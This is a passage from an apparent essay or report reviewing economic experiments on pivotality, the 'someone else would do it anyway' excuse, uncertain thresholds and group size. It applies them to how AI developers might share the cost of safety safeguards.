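In the non-pivotal condition, bids rose by 37 cents for each extra dollar that went to charity. They rose by only 61 cents for each extra dollar of dividend, although a dollar of dividend is worth a dollar, so Bonnefon and colleagues inferred that participants were not fully attending to the numbers. Dividing 37 by 61 to correct for this gives a valuation of about 61 cents per charity dollar. Participants were willing to pay this premium even though it went to the experimenters and did nothing for the charity. When they could donate directly at the end, only 24 per cent did.

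The next table shows how many cents bids rose for each extra dollar to charity. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if pivotality made no difference. Mechanical Turk and Prolific are recruitment platforms, and recruitment on Prolific targeted college graduates who used stock-trading platforms.

| Participants | Non-pivotal | Pivotal | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
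| Main sample | 37 | 55 | 0.13 |
| Mechanical Turk only | 51 | 65 | 0.46 |
| Prolific only | 27 | 49 | 0.14 |
| High school or less | 59 | 56 | 0.90 |
| College or higher | 33 | 55 | 0.08 |
| Separate sample, stakes five times as high | 30 | 56 | 0.18 |

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that being pivotal made no material difference and that their participants were close to purely deontological. They saw slight signs that college graduates cared about impact.

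The conclusion is stronger than the data allow. In every row but one, bids responded more to the charity's money when the bid decided whether the money moved. With the same correction for attention, the valuation is about 85 cents in the pivotal condition and 61 cents in the non-pivotal condition. The higher-stakes run used different people, so we can combine its result with the main sample's. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an average gap of 20 cents (*p* ≈ 0.04). The experiment is good evidence that an expressive motive exists and outweighed concern for impact in this setting, but it does not show that concern for impact was absent.

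### Paying for more impact

If people pay to change an outcome, they should pay more for a larger change. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues tested this with 527 experienced private investors in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2022). Each investor chose between two funds with the same risk and past returns, only one of which reduced carbon emissions. Investing €1,000 in that fund saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide for one group and five tonnes for another. For ten randomly selected investors, the researchers invested €1,000 according to their choices. Investors accepted higher fees for the sustainable fund, but those offered ten times the impact were not willing to pay significantly more.

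The investors had understood the offer. About 95 per cent could recall exactly how much carbon dioxide their fund saved, and those offered five tonnes were more likely to agree that the investment made a relevant contribution. When Heeb and colleagues varied past returns instead, willingness to pay changed strongly. When they repeated the experiment with 125 wealthy people who specialise in investing for social impact, willingness to pay was just as insensitive to the number of tonnes.

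Investors who saw two sustainable funds side by side would pay 28 per cent more for the one with ten times the impact. When both funds had only a tenth of that impact, investors offered almost the same amounts. They seem to have looked for the best option available and paid a customary price for it. The more positive investors felt about choosing a sustainable fund, the more they would pay, and these feelings did not depend on how much carbon dioxide the fund saved.

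By contrast, bidders in Bonnefon and colleagues' study paid roughly in proportion to the size of the donation. Heeb and colleagues suggest that people can easily weigh a dollar for charity against a dollar of their own, whereas few know what a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth. The benefits of most AI safety work are even harder to value, so the amount someone pays for it may be a poor measure of how much good they expect it to do.

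### Voting when one vote hardly counts

Voting differs from donating because its main cost may also depend on being pivotal. Suppose an ethical policy would cost a voter *m* if it passed. The voter values its benefits at *v*, gets an expressive value *w* from supporting it, and has a chance *q* of being decisive. A vote for the policy is worthwhile if *q* × *v* + *w* > *q* × *m*. As *q* shrinks, so do the expected benefit and cost, but *w* does not. If *m* is 100, *v* is 20 and *w* is 1, the voter should vote against the policy in a small committee, where *q* is high, but support it once *q* falls below one in 80.

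Feddersen and colleagues (2009) varied the chance of being pivotal in a laboratory vote between a moral outcome and a selfish one. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, participants mostly expressed deontological preferences. Votes, opinion polls and open letters in favour of AI safety are therefore weak evidence of willingness to pay, because few people who take part expect their own support to trigger the cost.

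### Harm that someone else would do anyway

The replacement excuse is the argument that a harmful act is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. Some AI developers make this argument about their rivals. Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, used it in 2016 when he told Parliament that other Western countries would quickly step in if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether such reasoning changes people's behavior.

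In the main experiment, 252 people, mostly students, watched a video of a mouse being gassed and could then take €10 if they agreed to have a healthy mouse killed the same way. Among those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 per cent took the money. The others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice would be killed. In these groups 58.6 per cent took it, and every mouse died. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

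Saving the eight mice is a weakest-link good, because all eight people must refuse the €10. Each person who refuses gives up €10 for only a chance of saving the mice. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other seven will all refuse should refuse only if the mice's lives are worth more than €20 to them. At a 10 per cent chance, the threshold is €100. Consistent with this, people who thought themselves less likely to be pivotal took the money more often, and the correlation was fairly strong (−0.54).

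Falk and colleagues found the same effect with charitable donations. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, where the charity got €120 only if nobody took the money, 58.3 per cent took it and no group donated. When participants repeated the choice, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among those deciding alone, which helps to rule out repetition as the cause. In a dispute over an earlier experiment with mice, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir had found that repeated play, not market interaction, eroded moral behaviour.

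Given how often people took the money, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2 per cent. Participants thought it was far higher, so accurate beliefs would probably have made them more selfish. Uninvolved observers made similar estimates, which suggests that participants had not adjusted their beliefs to suit their choices.

The link between beliefs and choices could also come from conditional cooperation. When a good requires everyone to cooperate, expecting the others to refuse the money is the same as expecting to be pivotal, so conditional cooperators, like those in Hillenbrand and Winter's experiment, will also look as if they care about being pivotal. Conformity is a less natural explanation for the difference between groups and individuals, since people deciding alone could also guess what most others would do.

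In the mouse groups, 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that they were not pivotal still turned down the €10, and the figure in the donation groups was almost identical. A few may have misunderstood the rules, but the rest behaved as people with an expressive motive would.

### When a social norm blocks the excuse

A social norm against an act might prevent people from using the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. An early version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people did not use this excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act as immoral, but that the possibility of being replaced made them more selfish where there was no norm. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious, and describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse.

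*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, found that people can stop obeying a norm they still accept. Participants traded for profit, and each trade cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so a person who abstained could reduce the total traded. In another, each trader could supply or buy everything, so abstaining made no difference. In the first market, 16 per cent of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 83 per cent in the second, although participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in both.

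Unscrupulous traders were not the main cause, since groups of people with middling moral preferences behaved just as badly. Ziegler and colleagues also gave some traders selected information from earlier sessions, which led them to expect more activity from others. Those traders became more active themselves. This suggests that their expectations caused the increase, though conformity could again be part of the reason.

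The excuse can also change perceived norms. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked about 2,400 people in Germany to make choices such as whether to travel from Munich to Paris by train or by a flight that was €25 cheaper. Some read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take their seat. In preliminary results, this made them more likely to choose the higher-emission option, particularly for travel and clothing. It also made them think selfish choices were more common and changed how acceptable they thought other people found such choices. A message that the seat might go to waste had a larger effect.

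Neither message altered the real consequences. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of participants and carried out one choice for each, either paying them the price difference or funding an equivalent cut in emissions. Choosing the train was just as likely to bring about a real cut after participants read the excuse as before, so the excuse alone changed their behaviour.

### The premises of the replacement excuse

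The excuse rests on several claims, each open to challenge. It assumes that someone else will certainly step in, when often this is only likely. If the chance is 70 per cent, refusing still prevents 30 per cent of the expected harm. Replacement may also be complete today but incomplete over several years. Danzer and Holzmann point out that people can reduce the harm in the long run by buying less of a harmful product, even if today's flight leaves whether or not they are on it.

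The substitute must also do at least as much harm. A less capable substitute may do less harm or take longer to do it, and delay alone can be valuable. Johnson argued that Britain's replacements would have fewer scruples, in which case refusing would make matters worse. That may be true of a particular seller, but every seller can make the same claim about its competitors, and they can't all be right.

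The assumption that one person's choice has no influence on anyone else's is also doubtful. Falk and colleagues ran a version of the donation experiment in which people chose in turn and could see earlier choices. About 32 per cent took the money while the donation was still intact, compared with 95 per cent once somebody had destroyed it by taking the money, which gave everyone after them an excuse to do the same.

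Finally, the excuse assumes that an act is not wrong if it leaves the outcome unchanged. Deontologists reject this assumption, and so did Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Consequentialists may accept the assumption for a single act, but they have to explain how eight people can jointly cause eight deaths without any of them doing wrong.

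Even if every premise holds, the excuse justifies only a refusal to stop alone, so a person who uses it sincerely should welcome a rule that would stop everyone. But *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) found no such increase in support. Participants in an experimental market made purchases that caused carbon emissions and then voted on a carbon price. Sharing the market with a second buyer, who could replace any purchase they gave up, reduced support for the price by five percentage points when the revenue went to the general state budget, and had no such effect under two other uses of the revenue.

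### Why the experiments disagree

Being pivotal made little difference to Bonnefon and colleagues' bidders but a large one to Ziegler and colleagues' traders. The main reason may be the cost of acting on one's values. Suppose a bidder in the stock auction would otherwise bid exactly the dividend, but adds 18.5 cents because the company gives 50 cents to charity. The bidder loses money only if the random price falls within those 18.5 cents, which happens about 9 per cent of the time, and then overpays by about 9 cents on average. The expected cost is less than one cent, or about 4 cents at the higher stakes. When the cost is this low, a weak expressive motive is enough to raise the bid, and the bidder has little reason to work out whether the bid affects the charity.

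Refusing the money in Falk and colleagues' experiments cost €10. Most people who were sure that refusing would change nothing took the money, and only about one in six gave up the €10 to act on their values alone. The same person could therefore act on values alone when doing so is cheap and consider the consequences when it is expensive. None of these experiments varied the cost widely enough within one task to test this explanation directly.

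The difference between giving and harming explains less, though it does affect how much people care. In *The Asymmetry in Responsible Investing Preferences*, Humphrey, Kogan and colleagues (2021) let people divide money between cash and a risky stock. Participants put about 30 per cent less into the stock when its payoffs came with equal deductions from a nonprofit they supported, but equal contributions hardly changed their choices. Bonnefon and colleagues' bidders also responded more to harm, cutting their bids by 46 cents for each dollar taken from charity and raising them by 28 cents for each dollar given. But Falk and colleagues found that deciding in a group made people more selfish both when they could kill mice and when they could donate, so the distinction cannot account for the different effects of pivotality.

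Visible responsibility may also restrain people. In the groups that decided simultaneously, nobody could tell whose choice had killed the mice or destroyed the donation. When people chose in turn, anyone who took the money first had plainly destroyed the donation, and 43.3 per cent of first movers did so, about the same share as among people deciding alone. A developer that would be seen as the first to abandon a shared safeguard is in a similar position. However, first movers also overestimated their influence, which could also explain their restraint. On average, they put the chance that everyone after them would refuse the money at 31 per cent, but only two of the 17 who refused saw the donation survive. In the second round, after most of them had seen the donation lost, 76.7 per cent took the money.

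## Beliefs about the risk and about where the threshold lies

Many threshold public goods exist to prevent a loss. Someone deciding whether to pay for one may not know how likely the loss is if the group misses the threshold, how large it would be, or how much the group must contribute. For these goods, *v* in the decision rule is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Uncertainty about the threshold affects *q*, the chance that a payment is decisive.

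### How likely the harm is

Milinski and colleagues (2008) varied the loss probability in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Thirty groups of six students took part, and each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and could not get it back. If the account held €120 by the end, all six kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they lost the rest with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, which they knew from the start.

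An equal share of the target was €20. The last two columns of the table show what a student could expect to keep if the other five paid their shares.

| Loss probability | Groups that reached €120 | Kept after paying €20 | Kept on average after paying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, a student did better by paying nothing, so the failure of all ten groups to reach the target is not a sign of poor cooperation. At 50 per cent, paying brought no gain on average. A selfish student had a strong reason to pay only when the risk was 90 per cent, and even then half of the groups narrowly missed the target.

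More recent work also finds that the prospect of a loss raises contributions, with an exception. In *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter compared several games with 624 participants. Contributions were higher with a threshold than without one, and higher still if missing the threshold triggered a loss. But *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a null result from an online public goods game.

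### How bad the harm would be

People give more to prevent a large loss than a small one. Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011), in *Crossing the Point of No Return*, put 384 students into groups of four and gave each 10 points. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every member, and a group that missed its threshold lost either 9 or 50 per cent of its earnings. Over ten rounds, contributions stayed fairly steady when the loss was 50 per cent and fell sharply when it was 9 per cent. In a final round at ten times the stakes, groups facing the small loss almost never reached the threshold. A 9 per cent loss was too small to give a selfish player a reason to contribute, as was the 10 per cent probability of loss in Milinski's game.

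When the size of the loss is uncertain, someone who cares only about average earnings will treat a loss that could be anything from €10 to €20 as if it were €15. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips, which required buying some at €1. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

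In some groups, the loss was equally likely to be any amount from €10 to €20. In others, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A spinning wheel settled the unknown amounts after everyone had paid.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal | Average number of chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
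| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Most students described themselves as risk-averse, but this had no detectable effect on their choices.

The test was mild, however. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula implies that paying an equal share was worthwhile for any loss above €5.25 if the others paid theirs, and even the smallest possible loss was nearly twice that. The experiment does not show what happens when people can't tell whether the loss will be trivial or ruinous.

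### How much contribution is enough

When students didn't know the threshold, their groups proposed to buy more chips than groups that knew it, but then bought about half as many. They bought 77 on average, which did nothing to reduce the risk because the lowest possible threshold was 100. Sixteen of these 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, only two failed to reach it, each because one member gave far less than promised.

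For example, suppose that missing the threshold costs each of ten players 100, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Once total contributions are within that range, each additional unit cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to the player who pays for it and 10 to the group. If a unit costs 0.80, the player should buy it.

If the threshold could lie anywhere between 50 and 250, one more unit cuts the risk by only half a percentage point. That is worth 0.50 to the player, who should stop paying even though the group would still gain 5 from each unit. But if everyone knows the threshold is exactly 150, the unit that takes the total from 149 to 150 is worth 100 to the person who buys it.

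More generally, let *L* be the loss probability, *D* the size of the loss to the payer and *R* the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. One more unit inside the range is then worth

*L* × *D* ÷ *R*

to the payer. A wide range spreads the chance of being pivotal thinly over many units. Each unit does a little good wherever it falls, which makes the problem much like a summation good with no threshold.

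The formula implies that cooperation should fail abruptly once the range passes a certain width. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), using the same game with five ranges, all centred on 150. An expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.05 to its buyer regardless, so buying was worthwhile only if the range was narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

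| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change occurred between the ranges 145–155 and 140–160, as the formula predicted. At 145–155, six groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. At 140–160, every group suffered the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so they do not count as a replication.

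### When uncertainty raises contributions

The same reasoning implies that an uncertain threshold can increase contributions if the good is valuable enough. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, proved this for games in which each person pays either a fixed amount or nothing. His theorem compares two single-peaked distributions of the threshold with the same average, one more spread out than the other. If the group is large enough to reach every possible threshold and the ratio of cost to value is below a certain cut-off, the equilibrium with contributions has at least as many contributors under the more spread-out distribution. When the good is worth much less, uncertainty can reduce contributions to zero.

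The example of the five developers shows both outcomes. Suppose they don't know how many payments the safeguard needs, and every number from one to five is equally likely. However many others pay, one developer's payment then has a 20 per cent chance of being decisive. If the safeguard is worth 30 to each developer, the payment brings an expected benefit of 6 and costs 10, so nobody pays. If the safeguard is worth 60, the expected benefit is 12 and all five pay. Had they known that the threshold was three, only three would have paid in either case. With that threshold, the two extra payments in the second case add nothing.

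*Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) reports an experiment with the same ratios. Students played in groups of five, with new partners each round. Contributing cost one token, and the good was worth three or six tokens to each member. The table compares the predicted number of contributors with the average from the eighth round onwards.

| Value of the good | Possible thresholds | Predicted contributors | Actual contributors |
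|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.43 |
| 6 | 2–4 | 4 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 1–5 | 5 | 3.56 |

Average contributions moved in the predicted direction, but by far less than predicted. In seven sessions, the range of possible thresholds changed halfway through. Contributions moved in the predicted direction in four of those sessions and in the opposite direction in three. The fall at the lower value comes from a single session.

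McBride also asked students how many others they expected to contribute, and worked out their perceived pivotality from the answers. About 65 per cent of decisions fitted the decision rule. The share of students who contributed rose from below half to about three quarters as perceived pivotality rose relative to the cost.

His widest range allows a cleaner comparison, because a student's chance of being pivotal was 20 per cent whatever the student believed about the others. Half of the students contributed when the good was worth three tokens, and 70 per cent did when it was worth six. This suggests that the value of the good affects whether people contribute even when their chance of being pivotal is fixed, although the students in the two conditions came from different sessions. Those who contributed when the good was worth three tokens each gave up a token for an expected return of 0.6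 tokens.

### Weakest-link goods

Barrett and Dannenberg used a summation game, in which the group's chips were added together. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, ran a similar game with 580 students in groups of ten and added a weakest-link version, in which a group avoided the loss only if every member reached the threshold. Each student had 20 tokens. In the weakest-link game, the known threshold was 15 tokens per person, and the uncertain thresholds ranged from 14 to 16 or from 10 to 20. In the summation game, the known threshold was 150 tokens in total, and the uncertain thresholds ranged from 140 to 160 or from 100 to 200. As in the earlier game, students first exchanged non-binding pledges.

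| Threshold | Average chance of success, weakest-link | Average chance of success, summation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range | 15% | 50% |

Uncertainty significantly reduced success in the weakest-link game but not in the summation game, although the theory had suggested that the summation game would suffer more. In the summation game with the wide range, contributing one more token cost €0.50 and was worth about €0.20 to the contributor. In the weakest-link game, a student who raised the group's lowest contribution by one token cut the risk of losing €15 by one eleventh, which was worth about €1.36, well above the cost.

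But a token has that value only if all nine others give at least as much. Average contributions to the weakest-link good hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain, but 5 per cent of students gave nothing when the range of possible thresholds was wide. If such students are spread randomly across ten-person groups, 40 per cent of the groups will contain at least one. In four of the ten groups, someone did give too little for the group to have any chance of success.

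The summation result conflicts with Barrett and Dannenberg's less than it first appears. Carlsson and colleagues charged half as much for the expensive tokens, which widens the range that cooperation can survive from 15.8 to about 33. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula therefore predicts their success at 140–160, but not their 50 per cent success rate at 100–200. The lower price also made it cheaper to be generous, and students in the newer experiment largely kept their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had played five practice rounds, in which they could have learned not to trust one another, while those in the newer experiment had none. With only ten groups in each condition, a moderate fall in success could also have gone undetected.

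### Learning more about the threshold

Repeated rounds seem to soften the effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, adapted Milinski's game for 240 people in groups of six. Each person had \$40 to contribute over ten rounds, and members of groups that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was \$120 succeeded 90 per cent of the time. When the threshold could be anything from \$0 to \$240, groups' average chance of success was 42 per cent. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that an earlier experiment with the same rules, by Dannenberg and colleagues, gave similar results of 100 and about 42 per cent.

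Groups cooperated more than the figure of 42 per cent suggests. With such a wide range, a group maximised its expected earnings by contributing about \$107, even though it would probably still fail. Groups contributed \$101 on average, while selfish players would have contributed about \$11 between them. The low success rate was mostly due to the uncertainty itself, not free riding.

Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold. Groups that learned it lay between \$84 and \$156 were no more likely to succeed than groups that received no news. Those that learned it lay between \$108 and \$132 contributed significantly more in the second half than groups without news. Their chance of success was 61 per cent, compared with 42 per cent without news, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only two of these ten groups reached \$132, which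 would have guaranteed success, although it would have cost each person only \$2 more than an equal share of \$120.

Who has the information also matters. In Fischbacher and colleagues' game, each student received a signal, a number from three to eight, and the group's threshold was the sum of its four signals. Sometimes all four students had the same signal and knew it, and sometimes the signals were private and differed. In both cases, the group would exactly reach the threshold if everyone contributed the amount of their own signal, and doing so was an equilibrium when the loss was 50 per cent.

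Few students used that strategy, especially when signals were private. With the larger loss, 20 per cent of choices followed the signal exactly when it was common and 7 per cent when it was private. In the first round, students with a signal of eight contributed about 7.3 points if the signal was common and 6.2 if it was private. Those with a private signal of three contributed slightly too much. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute this pattern to fairness, since a student with a high signal could expect others to have lower signals and contribute less. Groups with common signals reached the threshold more often.

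In all these experiments, people at least knew the odds of each possible threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier studies of what happens when the odds are unknown. Some found that groups do worse, and others found no significant difference.

### Which unknowns matter for AI

Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human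 extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an outstanding record, put it at 0.38 per cent. Both sets of estimates predate today's models.

These estimates combine the chance that safety efforts fall short with the chance of disaster if they do, so they are not loss probabilities in the sense used here. One researcher might answer 5 per cent after concluding that developers will almost certainly do enough, but that failure would be fatal. Another might give the same answer after concluding that developers will certainly do too little, but that disaster would follow only one time in 20. Neither answer shows how much an extra million dollars of safety research would reduce the risk.

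The formula *L* × *D* ÷ *R* combines the unknowns. Suppose a company would lose \$100 billion in an AI disaster, and the total safety spending needed to prevent one is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range \$10 billion wide. If its managers put the loss probability at 20 per cent, an extra dollar inside that range is worth \$2 to the company. If they put it at 5 per cent, the dollar is worth 50 cents and they have no selfish reason to spend it. If the range is \$40 billion wide, the loss probability must exceed 40 per cent for the spending to pay for itself.

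Uncertainty about the threshold is probably the biggest of the three obstacles for advanced AI. Developers can name possible disasters and put rough probabilities on them, but nobody knows how much testing, oversight or delay would be enough. The amount needed may also change as systems become more capable, whereas none of these experiments had a threshold that rose during the game. The problem is smaller for ordinary incidents, since the Singapore Consensus concluded that existing methods could have prevented many of them.

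The experiments suggest that this uncertainty will be most harmful for weakest-link safeguards, such as protection against misuse. The evidence is mixed for summation goods, which include much safety research. McBride's theorem also gives a reason why companies might react differently to the same uncertainty. A company whose leaders value success highly enough may invest more because the requirement could be high, while another may decide that no single payment is likely to matter.

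Sharing test results could help if developers now act on private evidence, as the students with private signals did. But better information may not narrow the range of possible thresholds enough. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when nature's threshold stays uncertain, countries need to create their own penalties, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Similarly, an AI regulator could require every developer to pass a stated set of tests and bar any that did not pass from the market. Developers would then know how to avoid the penalty, even if nobody knew whether the tests were strict enough to prevent a disaster.

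## Group size and unequal contributors

If 20 developers instead of five could benefit from the shared safeguard, more could help pay for it, but each could also more easily leave the cost to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups are, on balance, worse at providing shared benefits, and his argument has shaped most later work on collective action.

### Olson's argument

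Olson started from four premises about what happens as a group grows. Each member gets a smaller fraction of the total benefit from what the group pays for. Any one member, or any few, are less likely to gain enough to cover the whole cost. A single contribution becomes too small for anyone to notice, so nobody responds to it. And the cost of reaching an agreement rises. He concluded that very large groups provide nothing unless members have to pay, as taxpayers do, or contributors get a private reward, which he called a selective incentive.

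The safeguard is nonrivalrous, so it is worth 30 to each developer whether the group has five members or 20. Adding members reduces each developer's share of the total benefit but not the amount each one receives, so it need not reduce what a selfish developer would pay. It does widen the gap between that payment and the best one for the group, because each payment helps more members whose benefit the payer ignores.

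A threshold most weakens the premise that single contributions go unnoticed, because any one of them may be pivotal. Olson allowed that people would have a reason to pledge if their pledge decided whether the group got the good, but he expected each of them to hold out for a bribe.

Whether a few members can cover the cost depends on how the threshold changes as the group grows. Organising the payers remains a problem either way. Five developers can form ten different groups of three, while 20 can form 1,140.

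### Fixed and rising thresholds

If three payments are always enough, newcomers add potential payers without raising the number of payments required. If 60 per cent of developers must pay, every five newcomers add three required payments. The table shows the highest chance a developer could have of being pivotal in each case. The calculation uses the binomial formula and the payment rate among the other developers that makes this chance largest.

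| Developers | Three payments needed | 60% must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 31% | 26% |
| 20 | 29% | 18% |
| 100 | 27% | 8% |

A developer that pays 10 for a benefit of 30 breaks even if its payment has a 33 per cent chance of being decisive. In groups of ten or more, a selfish developer that thinks the others are all equally likely to pay should therefore never pay. If the safeguard were worth 40 to each developer, it would break even at 25 per cent. Paying could then be worthwhile in a group of any size with the fixed threshold, but not in a group of 20 with the rising one.

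The right-hand column is also a best case, in which each of the other developers has a chance of paying close to 60 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, a developer in a group of 100 has only a 1.3 per cent chance of being pivotal.

Agreeing on who will pay works equally well in large and small groups if the threshold is fixed. Whether there are five developers or 100, each of three named payers needs to be only 58 per cent sure that each of the other two will pay. With 60 named payers, each would have to be 98 per cent sure of every other one.

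Both cases could arise in AI. Three companies might build a misuse-detection tool that any number of newcomers could then use. A slowdown that every leading developer must join becomes harder to achieve each time another company catches up.

### The volunteer's dilemma

When one contributor is enough, a large group has an advantage because one member's sacrifice benefits everyone. But as *Let George Do It* points out, each member may also be more tempted to leave it to someone else. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modeled this problem as a game and linked it to diffusion of responsibility, in which people fail to act because others could act instead.

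Each of *n* players receives *v* if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer pays *c*. A volunteer is pivotal only if nobody else volunteers. Suppose all players volunteer with the same probability *p*. They are indifferent between volunteering and waiting when the chance of being pivotal equals the ratio of cost to benefit:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*v*

The chance that nobody at all volunteers is that ratio multiplied by one player's own chance of holding back:

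(1 − *p*)ⁿ = (*c*/*v*) × (1 − *p*)

The table gives the results when volunteering costs one fifth of the benefit.

| Players | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A player's chance of being pivotal is 20 per cent in every row. In a larger group, each player volunteers less often, by just enough to keep that chance at the break-even point. Because each player holds back more often, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20 per cent. On average, players earn no more than they would by always volunteering, so they gain nothing from having others who might help.

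*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested these predictions in the laboratory. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer. The theory could explain this result if it allowed for some randomness in people's choices. Individuals also differed widely in how readily they volunteered.

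Even a little randomness makes a large group much less likely to have no volunteer. If everyone volunteers at least 5 per cent of the time, for whatever reason, a group of 100 will have no volunteer at most 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the table. This assumes that people decide independently, so a hundred companies that all follow the same industry custom could still all hold back.

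### Feeling less effective in a crowd

People may also misjudge how group size affects their influence. *Illusions of efficacy* (Kerr, 1989) reports four experiments on this. In the first, participants correctly recognised that one person has less influence over whether a larger group reaches a threshold. In the next two, group size made no difference to a person's influence, but participants still felt more effective in smaller groups.

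In the last experiment, participants judged the group's chances rather than the individual's. When a third of the members had to contribute for the group to succeed, participants generally thought small groups were more likely to succeed, even in some conditions where large groups were. For example, if each person has a 50 per cent chance of contributing, a group of three that needs one contributor succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, while a group of 30 that needs ten succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If each person has only a 20 per cent chance, the small group succeeds 49 per cent of the time and the large one 6 per cent.

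Kerr attributed these errors to rules of thumb that people carry over from their experience of groups. A developer using the same rules might feel unimportant in a crowded industry even if it were one of only three companies that a safeguard depended on.

### Giving in groups of 100

Olson's prediction for large groups was hard to test while laboratories could seat only a few dozen people. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, connected four German laboratories so that about 100 people could play at once. Everyone received €1.20 in each of ten rounds and could put any part of it into a common pot with no threshold. Eight groups played under each condition.

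| Group size | Return to each member per €1 given | Return to the whole group | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Weimann and colleagues concluded that large groups can provide public goods in the same way as small ones. Average giving did not differ significantly between groups of 100 and groups of eight when each euro given was worth €4 to the larger group and €2 to the smaller one. But when it was worth €2 to both, members of the larger group gave half as much as members of the smaller one, a significant difference.

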